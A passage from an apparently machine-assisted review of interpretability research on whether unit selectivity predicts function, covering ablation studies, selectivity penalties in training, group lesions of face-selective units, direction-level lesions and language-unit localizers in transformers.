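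Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of feature maps from their CIFAR-10 networks, either setting each map's activity to zero or fixing it at its mean. Unexpectedly, using the mean did more damage, so they used zero throughout. The extra damage could come from small disturbances to the processing of every image, which add up over hundreds of maps. Amjad and colleagues found that the difference did not hold in general. Using zero did less damage in networks trained with dropout, probably because dropout had already trained them to work with silenced units. Using the mean did less damage in some layers of other networks. The better replacement also depended on the order of removal and on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its activity.

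Fixing a unit at any constant value is equivalent to deleting it and adding a constant to the input of each unit it feeds. The added constant is zero if the unit is fixed at zero, and the unit's average contribution if it is fixed at its mean. Replacing the unit's value with its value for another image preserves its normal range of activity but breaks its relationship with the other units. This can do more damage than setting the unit to zero, as it did for the earlier unit that carried only a nuisance variable.

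The borrowed value can also come from a matched image, as in Singh and Krishna's experiment with clean radar images. This tests only how much of the damage from speckle passes through the restored neurons. If speckle hardly changes a neuron's activity, restoring its clean value could have no effect, even if the neuron is vital for both clean and speckled images.

### Importance that single removals miss

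Redundancy can hide a unit's contribution however carefully an experimenter chooses the replacement. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative units from the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network to destroy its ability to classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. Removing any one of them would have suggested that it did nothing. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions* (2018) likewise attributes the absent or negative relationship between selectivity and importance to redundancy, since many other units in a layer can make up for a missing one.

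Removing single units may reveal least in the networks that generalize best. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that performed best on new images, relative to their training images, withstood the progressive removal of units better than the five that performed worst.

Training methods can also spread a class over more units. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, the largest drop in any class's accuracy from removing one unit there was much smaller, while overall accuracy was only 2% lower. In the layer below, the largest drops grew. Two networks with nearly equal accuracy can therefore give different results when single units are removed from the same layer.

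Removing several units reveals some of the importance that single removals miss. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit would most reduce accuracy on a chosen class. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Amjad and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Meyes and colleagues, in which removing two units together from a network trained to recognize digits often did more damage than the sum of removing each alone.

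These experiments used networks that are now old, and recent work has mostly changed the test instead of repeating it on newer ones. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) considers many combinations of missing units at once. If every combination is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(m \mid t, c) \propto P(c \mid t, m)$$

where *m* is a list of which units are present, *t* is the task and *c* means that the network answers correctly. Combinations that allow correct answers therefore get more weight. The importance of unit *i* is 1 minus the remaining uncertainty, in bits, about whether it is present:

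$$\text{importance}_i = 1 - H(m_i \mid t, c)$$

If a unit is present in half of the weighted combinations, its presence makes no difference and its importance is 0. If it is present in 90% of them, its importance is 0.53, and if the network never succeeds without it, its importance is 1.

Suppose two units are exact copies and either one is enough for a correct answer. Removing one at a time does no harm, so a single-unit test gives both an importance of zero. Under the Bayesian method, three of the four combinations succeed, and each unit is present in two of those three, so its importance is 0.08, which is still easy to overlook. The measure also doesn't show whether a unit helps or hurts. A unit absent from every successful combination gets an importance of 1, because the network works only without it.

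*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examines a language model with units that people can read as logical operations. One unit distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. According to the paper, the effect was small because training had spread the distinction over many units. The paper recommends removing the whole direction in the model's activations that carries the distinction, instead of a single unit.

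Weight size, which had seemed a better guide than selectivity, is a rough guide to the importance of individual connections. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* compares the largest 10% of a network's weights with the 10% whose removal affected accuracy most. The two sets overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Removing all of the largest 10% left accuracy 10% to 20% below its original level even after retraining. Nearly all of this lasting loss came from removing a narrow band of weights around the top 0.1%.

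Ablation is also limited, for single units and groups alike, because it shows only what a trained network depends on. A network that learned to use selective units might have performed equally well if it had never learned them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes that nearly all the work on whether selectivity matters had relied on removing single units, which cannot show whether networks have to become selective. To test that, researchers have to control selectivity during training.

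## Training networks to be less selective

Removing units from a trained network cannot show whether it had to learn selective ones. Two networks could both learn to tell toasters from bathtubs. The first has a toaster unit that responds with 1 to toasters and 0 to bathtubs, and a bathtub unit that does the opposite. Both units have a class selectivity index of 1. In the second network, unit P responds with 0.6 to toasters and 0.4 to bathtubs, and unit Q responds with 0.4 and 0.6, so each has an index of only 0.2. The second network can calculate a toaster score as 3P − 2Q, which is 1 for toasters and 0 for bathtubs. Removing the toaster unit would therefore ruin the first network's toaster score, even though a network can calculate the same score without such a unit.

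### Selectivity in the loss

To find out whether real classifiers can do without selective units, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \; - \; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_u$$

The first part is the cross-entropy, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network assigns to class *c*. The second part contains the network's mean class selectivity, $\mu_{SI}$, which averages the index $SI_u$ over the $U_l$ units in each layer and then over the *L* layers. This two-step average keeps the later layers, which have more units, from dominating. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer because its units have to prefer their own classes.

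α sets the direction and strength of the pressure on selectivity. If α is −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds a penalty of 0.35 to the loss, and lowering selectivity to 0.22 cuts this penalty by 0.13. Training therefore favours lower selectivity as long as the cross-entropy rises by less than the penalty falls. A positive α turns the penalty into a reward, so training favours higher selectivity. When α is zero, training proceeds as usual.

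### Accuracy with less selectivity and with more

Leavitt and Morcos trained a version of VGG-16 and several ResNets. ResNets are classifiers with skip connections, and the number in each one's name is its number of layers. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. For most values of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starts.

| Network and images | Change in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
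|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | About 2% lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5% lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | About 1% lower |

ResNet50 also gained about 1% on Tiny ImageNet. These networks could lose most of their class selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy, although they were only moderately selective to begin with. In a task with 200 classes, a unit that responds equally to half of them and not at all to the rest has a selectivity index of 0.34, close to ResNet18's usual mean of 0.35.

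The evidence that reducing selectivity improves accuracy is weaker than the evidence that networks can do without selectivity. The improvement appeared on Tiny ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* applied a penalty with α = −1 to most of a ResNet-50 learning the full ImageNet, and the penalty made little difference over the first 20 passes through the images.

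Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network that Leavitt and Morcos tested. The drop was significant even at the smallest reward, α = 0.1, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. They considered three explanations other than selectivity itself. In ResNet20, the reward left many units permanently silent, but accuracy still collapsed with an activation function that prevents this. A unit can also get a high selectivity index by responding to almost no images, but at α = 0.7, when accuracy had already dropped, most units still responded to at least 80% of images. Finally, the reward had not locked units into the first class they preferred, since almost all of them changed their preferred class at least once during training.

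The penalty's effect also depended on which layers it was applied to. When Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity only in the first three layers, accuracy improved in ResNet18 and hardly changed in ResNet20. Penalizing only the last three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, and only when the penalty was weak, and it lowered ResNet20's accuracy. Class selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output, where Lindsay and Miller also found that tuning was a better guide to function.

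### Whether the selectivity had only moved

A network could satisfy the penalty by raising its units' resting levels, which lowers their index without changing what they distinguish, as the toaster unit with 2 added to every response showed earlier. Leavitt and Morcos therefore also used other measures, including precision, the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to a single class. The penalty lowered precision, which adding a constant to every response can't do because it leaves the order of the images unchanged. They also got similar results when they directly penalized *d*′, a measure of how far apart a unit's responses to different classes lie relative to their spread. Changing the resting level doesn't affect *d*′ either.

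The network could also keep its selectivity in combinations of units, as with P and Q in the example. Neither unit strongly prefers toasters, but 3P − 2Q recovers the original toaster unit exactly. If the penalty had caused only this kind of mixing, the selective directions would still exist, and the experiment would have shown only that they need not align with single units.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the selectivity penalty had only mixed the units linearly. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of units in two networks that match best. Rotating a layer's activity, or mixing its units in any other reversible linear way, does not change the result. They measured how much networks trained with the same penalty differed from one another, then compared them with ordinary networks. If the penalty had only mixed the units, the two sets of differences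 should have been similar. The penalized networks differed more from the ordinary ones than from each other at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18.

This comparison shows that the penalty changed the networks' activity in some deeper way, but it does not measure selectivity. To measure selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation with the highest mean class selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, so selectivity had decreased in combinations of units as well as in single units. However, the search considered only combinations at right angles to each other. The combinations that recover the toaster and bathtub units from P and Q are not at right angles, so the search could underestimate selectivity hidden in this way.

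In the last two convolutional layers, the maximum hardly changed, whatever the penalty. This is expected because the readout scores each class with a weighted combination of the final units, and those scores must be selective if the network is accurate. The penalty can spread class information over many units, but a layer that feeds a successful linear readout must still contain class-selective directions.

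### Corrupted and adversarial images

Networks with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs can still fail on different images. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos applied the same penalty and reward and tested the networks on two kinds of altered images. Some had natural corruptions, such as blur and noise. Others were adversarial images, which an attacker makes by using the network's gradients to find small changes that cause errors.

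Lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural image corruptions. In ResNet18, a selectivity penalty of α = −2 raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains for all 15 kinds of corruption. Better accuracy on clean images explains little of this gain, because the penalty raised clean accuracy by at most 4% of its original value, while accuracy on corrupted images rose by about a quarter. However, networks with higher selectivity resisted adversarial attacks better.

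Conversely, training that makes networks more robust to corruptions lowered their selectivity, and training on adversarial images raised it. Leavitt and Morcos propose that dimensionality, the number of independent ways a layer's activity varies, explains the relationship. Early layers had higher dimensionality in the less selective networks, and adversarial images increased it more than corrupted ones did. They suggest that when selectivity is low, units take part more consistently across images, which gives an attacker more to exploit. However, selectivity did not affect robustness to natural adversarial examples, unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

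A network can therefore do without selectivity on clean images but behave differently on other images because it lacks it, so anyone who calls selectivity unnecessary has to specify which images they mean.

### Selective units early in training

If networks can do without class-selective units, it is puzzling that ordinary training produces them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, by Leavitt, Morcos and three other researchers, investigated this by tracking ResNet-50 as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level in the first three of the network's four blocks of layers, but stayed high in the last block.

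The researchers removed units at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In two of the first three blocks, this clearly did more damage in the early epochs than later, but even in the early epochs, removing units at random did more damage. Throughout training, removing selective units from the last block did more damage than removing random ones.

They also penalized selectivity in the first three blocks, with α = −20. If the penalty began at the start of training, the network learned much worse and never caught up while the penalty remained. If it began even one epoch later, accuracy was close to normal. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs did not help.

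The paper describes the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network as a vestige of this first phase. Early in training, activity in the early layers closely resembles activity in the late ones. The researchers speculate that the network is almost linear at this stage, and that late layers use class information from early layers as a crude shortcut. If so, a unit's preference can reflect a role it played during training but no longer plays.

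The evidence that early selectivity is essential is weaker than the paper suggests. When the researchers switched the penalty off after four epochs, the network recovered by epoch 20, so it could learn well despite missing the early peak. The penalty was also very strong. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the cross-entropy of 6.9 for a network guessing evenly among 1,000 classes. A penalty this large may have done some of the harm by overwhelming the task before the network had learned anything. The results with weaker penalties fit that explanation, since α = −5 did less harm and α = −1 made little difference.

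### Dispensable units and idle ones

Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a convolutional network to perform well. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), which reviews the same experiments, concludes more narrowly that selectivity is not necessary for better performance. Both conclusions are about the networks that training can produce, so they leave open what a selective unit does in a network that has one.

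The second toaster network, with its mixed units, shows that a network can recognize toasters without a toaster unit. In the first network, however, the toaster score still depends entirely on that unit. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that networks penalized for selectivity may learn different solutions from ordinary ones, and their comparison of the networks' activity suggests that they do. The experiments therefore rule out only one reason for inferring a unit's function from its tuning, which is that good classification requires selective units. To find out whether a particular selective unit contributes, an experimenter still has to intervene on the network that contains it.

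The results also provide little evidence about selectivity for simpler features. A unit that responds only to vertical edges may have almost the same mean response to every class, because most photographs contain vertical edges. Its class selectivity index would be near zero and the penalty would hardly affect it, even though it is sharply tuned. A network with very little class selectivity could be full of such units. The experiments also covered only convolutional image classifiers.

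Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, tried to discourage a broader kind of selectivity in other networks. They looked for units whose activity was unusually far from its average, which they took as a sign that the unit responds to one rare feature, and modified the training step to push such units back towards the average. The language model BERT improved from 79.6 to 80.5 on a set of language tests, and image transformers gained 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet. These gains are weak evidence that selectivity was hurting the networks' performance. In one of the transformers, the method lowered the measure of selectivity by only 0.013% per update on average. A simpler method that slightly raised the measure gave two of the three transformers nearly the same accuracy, so the benefit might come from disturbing the units during training, much as dropout does.

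In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers trust descriptions of single units because the descriptions are intuitive, often without checking that the units matter to the network. Searching for the image that best activates a unit can also mislead. If the unit responds to random noise, the search may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise that activates the unit in practice. They also suggest that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. The training experiments don't fully support that suggestion, because a network may still use a unit that it could do without.

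Their proposal for better hypotheses is more useful. They start with the claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, which no experiment could refute, and revise it until it leads to definite predictions. If a network needs single neurons that are selective for curves, removing them should lower accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective neurons should lower it further. If the network relies more on selectivity spread across neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should lower accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

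## Lesioning groups of selective units and directions across units

The strongest evidence that selectivity can predict function in vision models comes from group lesions, in which researchers silence many units at once. What a lesion reveals about tuning depends on how they choose the group.

### Choosing units by the damage they cause

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, asked why the human brain has separate regions for recognizing faces. They found that networks trained only on objects were poor at recognizing faces, and networks trained only on faces were poor at recognizing objects. A network trained on both tasks developed largely separate systems for them, although nothing in its design required this.

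The network was a VGG-16 trained to identify 1,714 people and 423 object categories. Dobs and colleagues ranked its feature maps by how much removing them impaired each task. The top 20% for each task in the last convolutional layer became the "face units" and "object units". *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* (Miao and Dobs, 2025) reports that removing the face units cut face accuracy from 92.54% to 30.45%, and removing the object units cut object accuracy from 52.34% to 21.19%.

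The researchers chose units by how much removing them hurt performance on a task, so a large loss on that task was expected. It is more informative that removing the face units mainly impaired performance on faces. This shows that the network has separable groups of units for the two tasks, but not that a unit's preference indicates which group it belongs to, because the researchers did not use preferences to choose the units.

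Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, tested that link in the same network. They measured the face selectivity of feature maps in four ways, using a localizer, a set of contrasting pictures that neuroscientists use to find face regions in the brain, and compared each measure with the ranking by damage. A ratio index similar to the class selectivity index matched the ranking most closely, with a rank correlation of −0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in rank. The correlation is probably negative because the most important map had rank 1, so a high index went with a low rank number. The other three measures agreed with one another but not with the ranking by damage.

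One reason may be that the localizer compares faces with other pictures, while the network has to tell people apart. Suppose one unit responds with 5 to every face and 1 to every object. Another responds with 6 to half of the people, 0 to the other half and 1 to every object. The first is more face-selective, with an index of 0.67 against 0.5, but only the second helps to tell people apart.

A decoding test would not have revealed the problem. Lado and Dobs used each of the four measures to choose 96 maps, then trained a classifier to identify 100 people from the maps' activity. Accuracy was about the same for every measure.

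Retraining can also reverse the damage. Miao and Dobs retrained the network on both tasks while keeping the face units permanently silent, and its accuracy on faces recovered fully. It also recovered when the object units were silent too. They did not identify the units that took over, so the network may have developed new face units or spread the task across more units.

### Choosing units by what they respond to

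In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) directly tested whether tuning predicts function by lesioning units chosen for their selectivity and measuring the damage. They used AlexNet trained without category labels. The training method, Barlow Twins, teaches a network to give similar outputs for two distorted versions of the same photograph while keeping the parts of its output from duplicating one another.

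The localizer had 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and words, plus 144 scrambled pictures. A unit was a single artificial neuron, not a whole feature map. It counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each other kind of picture. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words.

Prince and colleagues measured recognition by training a linear readout on the intact network's last hidden layer to classify photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The correct category was among the readout's top five answers for 61.5% of photographs. They then set all the units selective for one kind of picture to zero in all seven layers, without any retraining.

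ImageNet has no "face" category, so the experiment could not test face recognition directly. Silencing the face units reduced accuracy most for several dog breeds and for categories whose photographs include people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle". In the ten most affected categories, accuracy fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy in those categories by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten categories using half of the test photographs and measured the change in accuracy on the other half, so chance errors in the choice did not inflate the result.

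Over all 1,000 categories, the damage from one lesion was almost unrelated to the damage from another, with an average correlation of 0.02. But the more strongly a category activated a group in the intact network, the more silencing that group reduced accuracy on the category. The average correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The relationship was nearly as strong (−0.54) when Prince and colleagues silenced only the most face-selective 1% of units in each layer, but it almost disappeared when they silenced random groups of the same size.

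The groups' names were a less reliable guide to their function than their responses. Silencing the "word" units impaired recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. Prince and colleagues suggest this may be because ImageNet contains little writing, or because of a link between letters and thin-lined objects such as insects. A researcher with only the localizer results would have described these units as serving words, because the localizer contained no insects.

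Prince and colleagues attribute the link between activity and damage partly to the rule that replaces negative sums with zero, because under it a unit influences later layers only when it is active. Some of the correlation is also expected, as in Hayne and colleagues' experiment, because setting more active units to zero is a larger change. The damage does not show whether a unit's activity favours or opposes the category it prefers, as with unit 2 in the two-unit example.

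Prince and colleagues also tested how the groups were connected by silencing face-selective units in the first five layers. This strongly reduced the sixth layer's response to faces relative to its response to other pictures. Lindsay and Miller found that boosting units tuned to an orientation in one layer did not reliably boost similarly tuned units in later layers. The two results may not conflict, because Lindsay and Miller scaled units in one layer by modest amounts, while Prince and colleagues removed whole groups from five layers. Faces and scenes also differ far more than two orientations do.

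### Why groups are more predictable than their members

The effects of lesioning groups of units can follow tuning closely even when tuning poorly predicts the effects of lesioning single units. Suppose that face tuning and helpfulness for recognizing faces are both normally distributed across units, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they correlate at only 0.3. Units with a tuning of 2 then have an average helpfulness of 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.95, so about 26% of them would make face recognition worse.

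For a group of 400 units with a tuning of 2, the average helpfulness is 0.6, with a standard error of only 0.05 if the units' departures from the expected value are independent. The group is almost certain to help with faces, even though roughly a hundred of its members do not. In a real network the departures may be correlated and so cancel less completely.

The weak correlations from single-unit ablation are therefore compatible with the strong effects of group lesions. Selectivity can be a good way to find a set of units that matters for faces, even if it is a poor guide to what any one of them does.

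### Driving and suppressing face units

Lesions test only necessity. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* also tested sufficiency, by driving face-selective units in a model called Topo-Omni. Topo-Omni is built from an existing model that handles video, sound and text, with its units placed on a two-dimensional sheet to imitate the cortex.

They did not set units to zero. For each category *c*, they calculated how much each unit's mean response to that category exceeded its mean response to the others:

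$$\mathbf{v}_c = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{c} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{not } c}$$

They then added a multiple of this list to the activity of the selected units to drive them, or subtracted it to suppress them. If a unit's mean response is 3 to faces and 1 to other pictures, then at full strength, driving it raises its mean response to non-faces from 1 to 3, and suppressing it lowers its mean response to faces from 3 to 1.

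When the researchers activated 15% of the face-selective units, the model classified nearly every picture as a face. Activating units selective for bodies, scenes or objects had similar but much weaker effects. Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units reduced accuracy on faces almost to zero but left accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing the units selective for those other categories barely reduced accuracy on faces.

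These effects are striking because the face units were only modestly selective, with an average *d*′ for faces of 0.36. If responses to faces and non-faces are normally distributed with equal spread, a unit with that *d*′ responds more to a random face than to a random non-face only about 60% of the time.

However, the intervention can succeed even if some units influence the output in the opposite direction to their preference. For a linear readout with weights $w_i$, adding $\mathbf{v}_c$ to a group of units *G* changes the output by

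$$\Delta y = \sum_{i \in G} w_i v_{c,i}$$

In the two-unit example, the mean response to toasters exceeds the mean response to bathtubs by 2 in unit 1 and by 1 in unit 2. Adding these amounts to the units' responses changes the output by 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, which raises the score of every bathtub from −1 to +1, so the network classifies it as a toaster. Adding 1 to unit 2 alone would change the score by −2, moving it further toward bathtub.

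If the group contains every unit that feeds the readout, the change equals the difference between the average outputs for the two categories. Driving all the units must therefore work for any linear readout that separates the categories. Topo-Omni has many nonlinear layers, so the formula applies only loosely, but it shows why the small fraction of units matters. Driving 15% of the face units was enough, which is evidence that those units together push the model towards reporting faces.

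### Whether spatial training makes tuning and function agree

Topo-Omni's training included a spatial loss, which encourages neighbouring units to respond alike:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{corr}(r_{ij}, d_{ij})\right), \qquad d_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{distance}_{ij}}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the responses of units *i* and *j*, and $d_{ij}$ is their closeness on the sheet, which is 0.5 for units one step apart and 0.2 for units four steps apart. The loss is lowest when the closest pairs of units have the most similar responses.

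This formula doesn't include the units' effect on the output, so it gives no direct reason for tuning and function to agree. It could even make them disagree for single units, because preference and influence diverge when units share variation unrelated to the category. But it also gathers similar units into patches, which makes a group easier to target.

When the same model was trained on the same videos without the spatial loss, its selective units were about as numerous and as selective as Topo-Omni's, but scattered over the sheet. The paper does not report driving or suppressing units in this control model, so its results do not establish whether the spatial loss changed the relationship between tuning and function. Prince and colleagues found that lesioning a group of units caused selective damage in a network trained without a spatial loss, so the loss is not required for such damage.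 Researchers have also used localizers to find groups of units to ablate in ordinary language models.

Each unit on Topo-Omni's sheet is a weighted combination of the original model's units. After each layer, Topo-Omni multiplies the activity by a square matrix of weights to place it on the sheet, then reverses the multiplication before the next layer. If the reversal is exact, this changes every unit's tuning but not the model's output. A single unit's tuning therefore depends partly on which combinations a researcher or training method defines as units.

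### Functions carried by directions

A network can keep two functions completely separate without giving either of them its own units. Suppose that a network judges whether a person in a photograph is smiling, *A*, and whether the person is facing left, *B*. Each is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and all four combinations are equally common. Two units respond as follows:

$$u_1 = A + B, \qquad u_2 = A - B$$

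Half the sum of the units gives *A*, and half their difference gives *B*. Setting either unit to zero lowers accuracy to 75% on both questions. A researcher who silenced them one at a time would conclude that the two functions share a mechanism.

Subtracting the two units' average from each unit removes the direction they share. Unit 1 becomes *B* and unit 2 becomes −*B*. Their sum is now always zero, so the network's accuracy at judging whether the person is smiling falls to chance, but it still judges which way the face points perfectly. Removing the difference between the units has the reverse effect. Lesioning directions therefore produces a perfect double dissociation that lesioning single units could not reveal.

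Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, found a similar arrangement in a network trained to recognize people by their faces. A random 3% of its output units was enough to identify people accurately. Individual units predicted a person's gender and the viewpoint of the photograph only weakly, but many units together encoded both. Across the whole population, identity, gender and viewpoint separated into different sets of directions, while each unit's response mixed all three.

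They concluded that the analogy with neural tuning does not hold for such units. For example, a unit that responds slightly more to women than to men is not a gender unit, because its response also depends on who the person is and on the camera angle. These analyses show what a researcher can read from the units, but not what the network would lose without a particular direction.

Saha and colleagues tested removing directions in recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time. The networks had learned eleven simple tasks of the kind used in animal experiments. The researchers focused on two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger.

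They compared several ways of dividing the activity into a part for each task and a remainder:

- The strictest assigns whole units to tasks.
- An orthogonal division may first rotate the activity, so that each part consists of directions at right angles to those of the others.
- A linear division also allows directions that are not at right angles. This would help if, for instance, unit 1 carried *A* + *B* and unit 2 carried only *B*. *A* would then change the activity along one axis and *B* along a diagonal, and no rotation could give each its own axis.

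The researchers trained the rotated and linear divisions so that each part was enough for its task. They then held one part at zero while the network ran, converted the activity back to the original units and measured accuracy. Their double dissociation score rises when this impairs the intended task and falls when it impairs the other.

| Division | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
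| Units assigned by selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The two networks differ in their activation functions. One uses softplus, a smooth version of the rule that replaces negative sums with zero, so its outputs are never negative. The other uses tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1. A unit's selectivity is the share of its variation that came from each task. In the softplus network, 74% of units specialized in one of the two tasks, and removing them produced a clear double dissociation. In the tanh network, 30% of units appeared specialized, but removing them harmed the other task so much that the score was zero. A computer search for a better assignment of whole units raised the score only to 0.08.

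Selectivity thus predicted function well in one network and failed to predict it in the other, although both had learned the same tasks. This fits the suggestion by Prince and colleagues that activity reveals function more reliably when units can pass on only positive signals. But limiting units to positive signals isn't enough by itself, because VGG-16 also does this and its tuning values predicted gradient values only loosely.

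The scores for directions also need some caution. Every rotation is a linear division, so the best linear division must score at least as high as the best rotation. In the softplus network, the linear division scored 0.70 and the rotation 0.73, so the training did not find the best linear division. Tasks that share no computation are also the easiest to separate. Even so, the tanh result is causal evidence that a network can have separable functions without separate units for them.

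The evidence from vision models in the same study is weaker. Saha and colleagues looked for separate directions for an image's content, such as the objects in a scene, and its style, such as its colours and texture. They trained a method to divide a model's activity into a content part and a style part, using pairs of images that shared one property but not the other. To test the division, they found the images with the most similar activity to each test image, separately for each part. If the division works, the nearest images in the content part show the same scene as the test image, and those in the style part have the same style.

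The abstract describes content and style as dissociating under ablation, but the paper evaluates the vision models with this retrieval test. Like decoding, retrieval shows that the two kinds of information occupy different directions. It cannot show that the network uses them separately, because a classifier could ignore most of the content part. Testing this would require removing each part and checking whether the network still recognizes the objects.

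## Selective neurons and learned features in language models

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit's activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing its value determined whether the network wrote positive or negative ones. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest found that a classifier could detect sentiment almost as well without this "sentiment neuron", because other units carried much of the same information.

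Most language models are now transformers. They divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. Each token has its own residual stream, a running total that every layer adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, whose thousands of neurons process each token separately. A "unit" in this research can be one of these neurons or a single coordinate of the residual stream.

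### Finding language units with a localizer

Neuroscientists locate a person's language regions by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same localizer on language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, which makes 131,072 units. They ranked the units by a *t*-statistic:

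$$t = \frac{m_s - m_n}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2/240 + \sigma_n^2/240}}$$

Here $m_s$ and $m_n$ are the means of a unit's absolute activity for sentences and non-words, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_n$ are the standard deviations. A unit with means of 1.2 and 0.9 and standard deviations of 0.5 has a *t* of 6.6.

Researchers set the top 1% of units, the language units, to zero in ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models continue with "jumps over the lazy dog". They wrote the same or nearly the same after losing a random 1% of their units, but produced gibberish without the language units. Removing only the top 0.125% of units lowered scores on three sets of language tests, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

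The localizer therefore found units that the models need, but the experiment does not show that these units serve only language. People with damage to their language regions can often still do arithmetic. But because a language model receives every task as text, it cannot do any task without its language units, as AlKhamissi and colleagues point out. This rules out the double dissociation that would show that the units have a specialized function.

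### Whether outlier units explain the damage

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that the damage from setting language-selective units to zero may have nothing to do with their selectivity. Language models have a few outlier units whose activity is up to twenty times larger than that of other units in the same layer. Even storing these units' values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Selecting units by differences in activity may pick out these outliers because all their values are large, and setting them to zero pushes the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

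The *t*-statistic partly prevents units from ranking highly just because their activity is large, since it divides by the spread. A unit with twenty times the activity and twenty times the spread has the same *t*. But an outlier with large, steady activity could still rank highly. If its means are 20 for sentences and 19.5 for non-words, with standard deviations of 1, its *t* is 5.5. Setting this unit to zero lowers its mean activity for sentences by 20, even though it responds to sentences only 0.5 more than to non-words.

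In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used a similar localizer to find the units that best distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. When they ran it separately on two halves of the sentences for a phenomenon, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". If the localizer always picked outliers, the units selected from the two halves of the data should again have largely overlapped, but only 1% did. The localizer therefore does not pick the same outliers for every contrast, but some of the units it selects with the real contrast could still be outliers with a small but steady preference.

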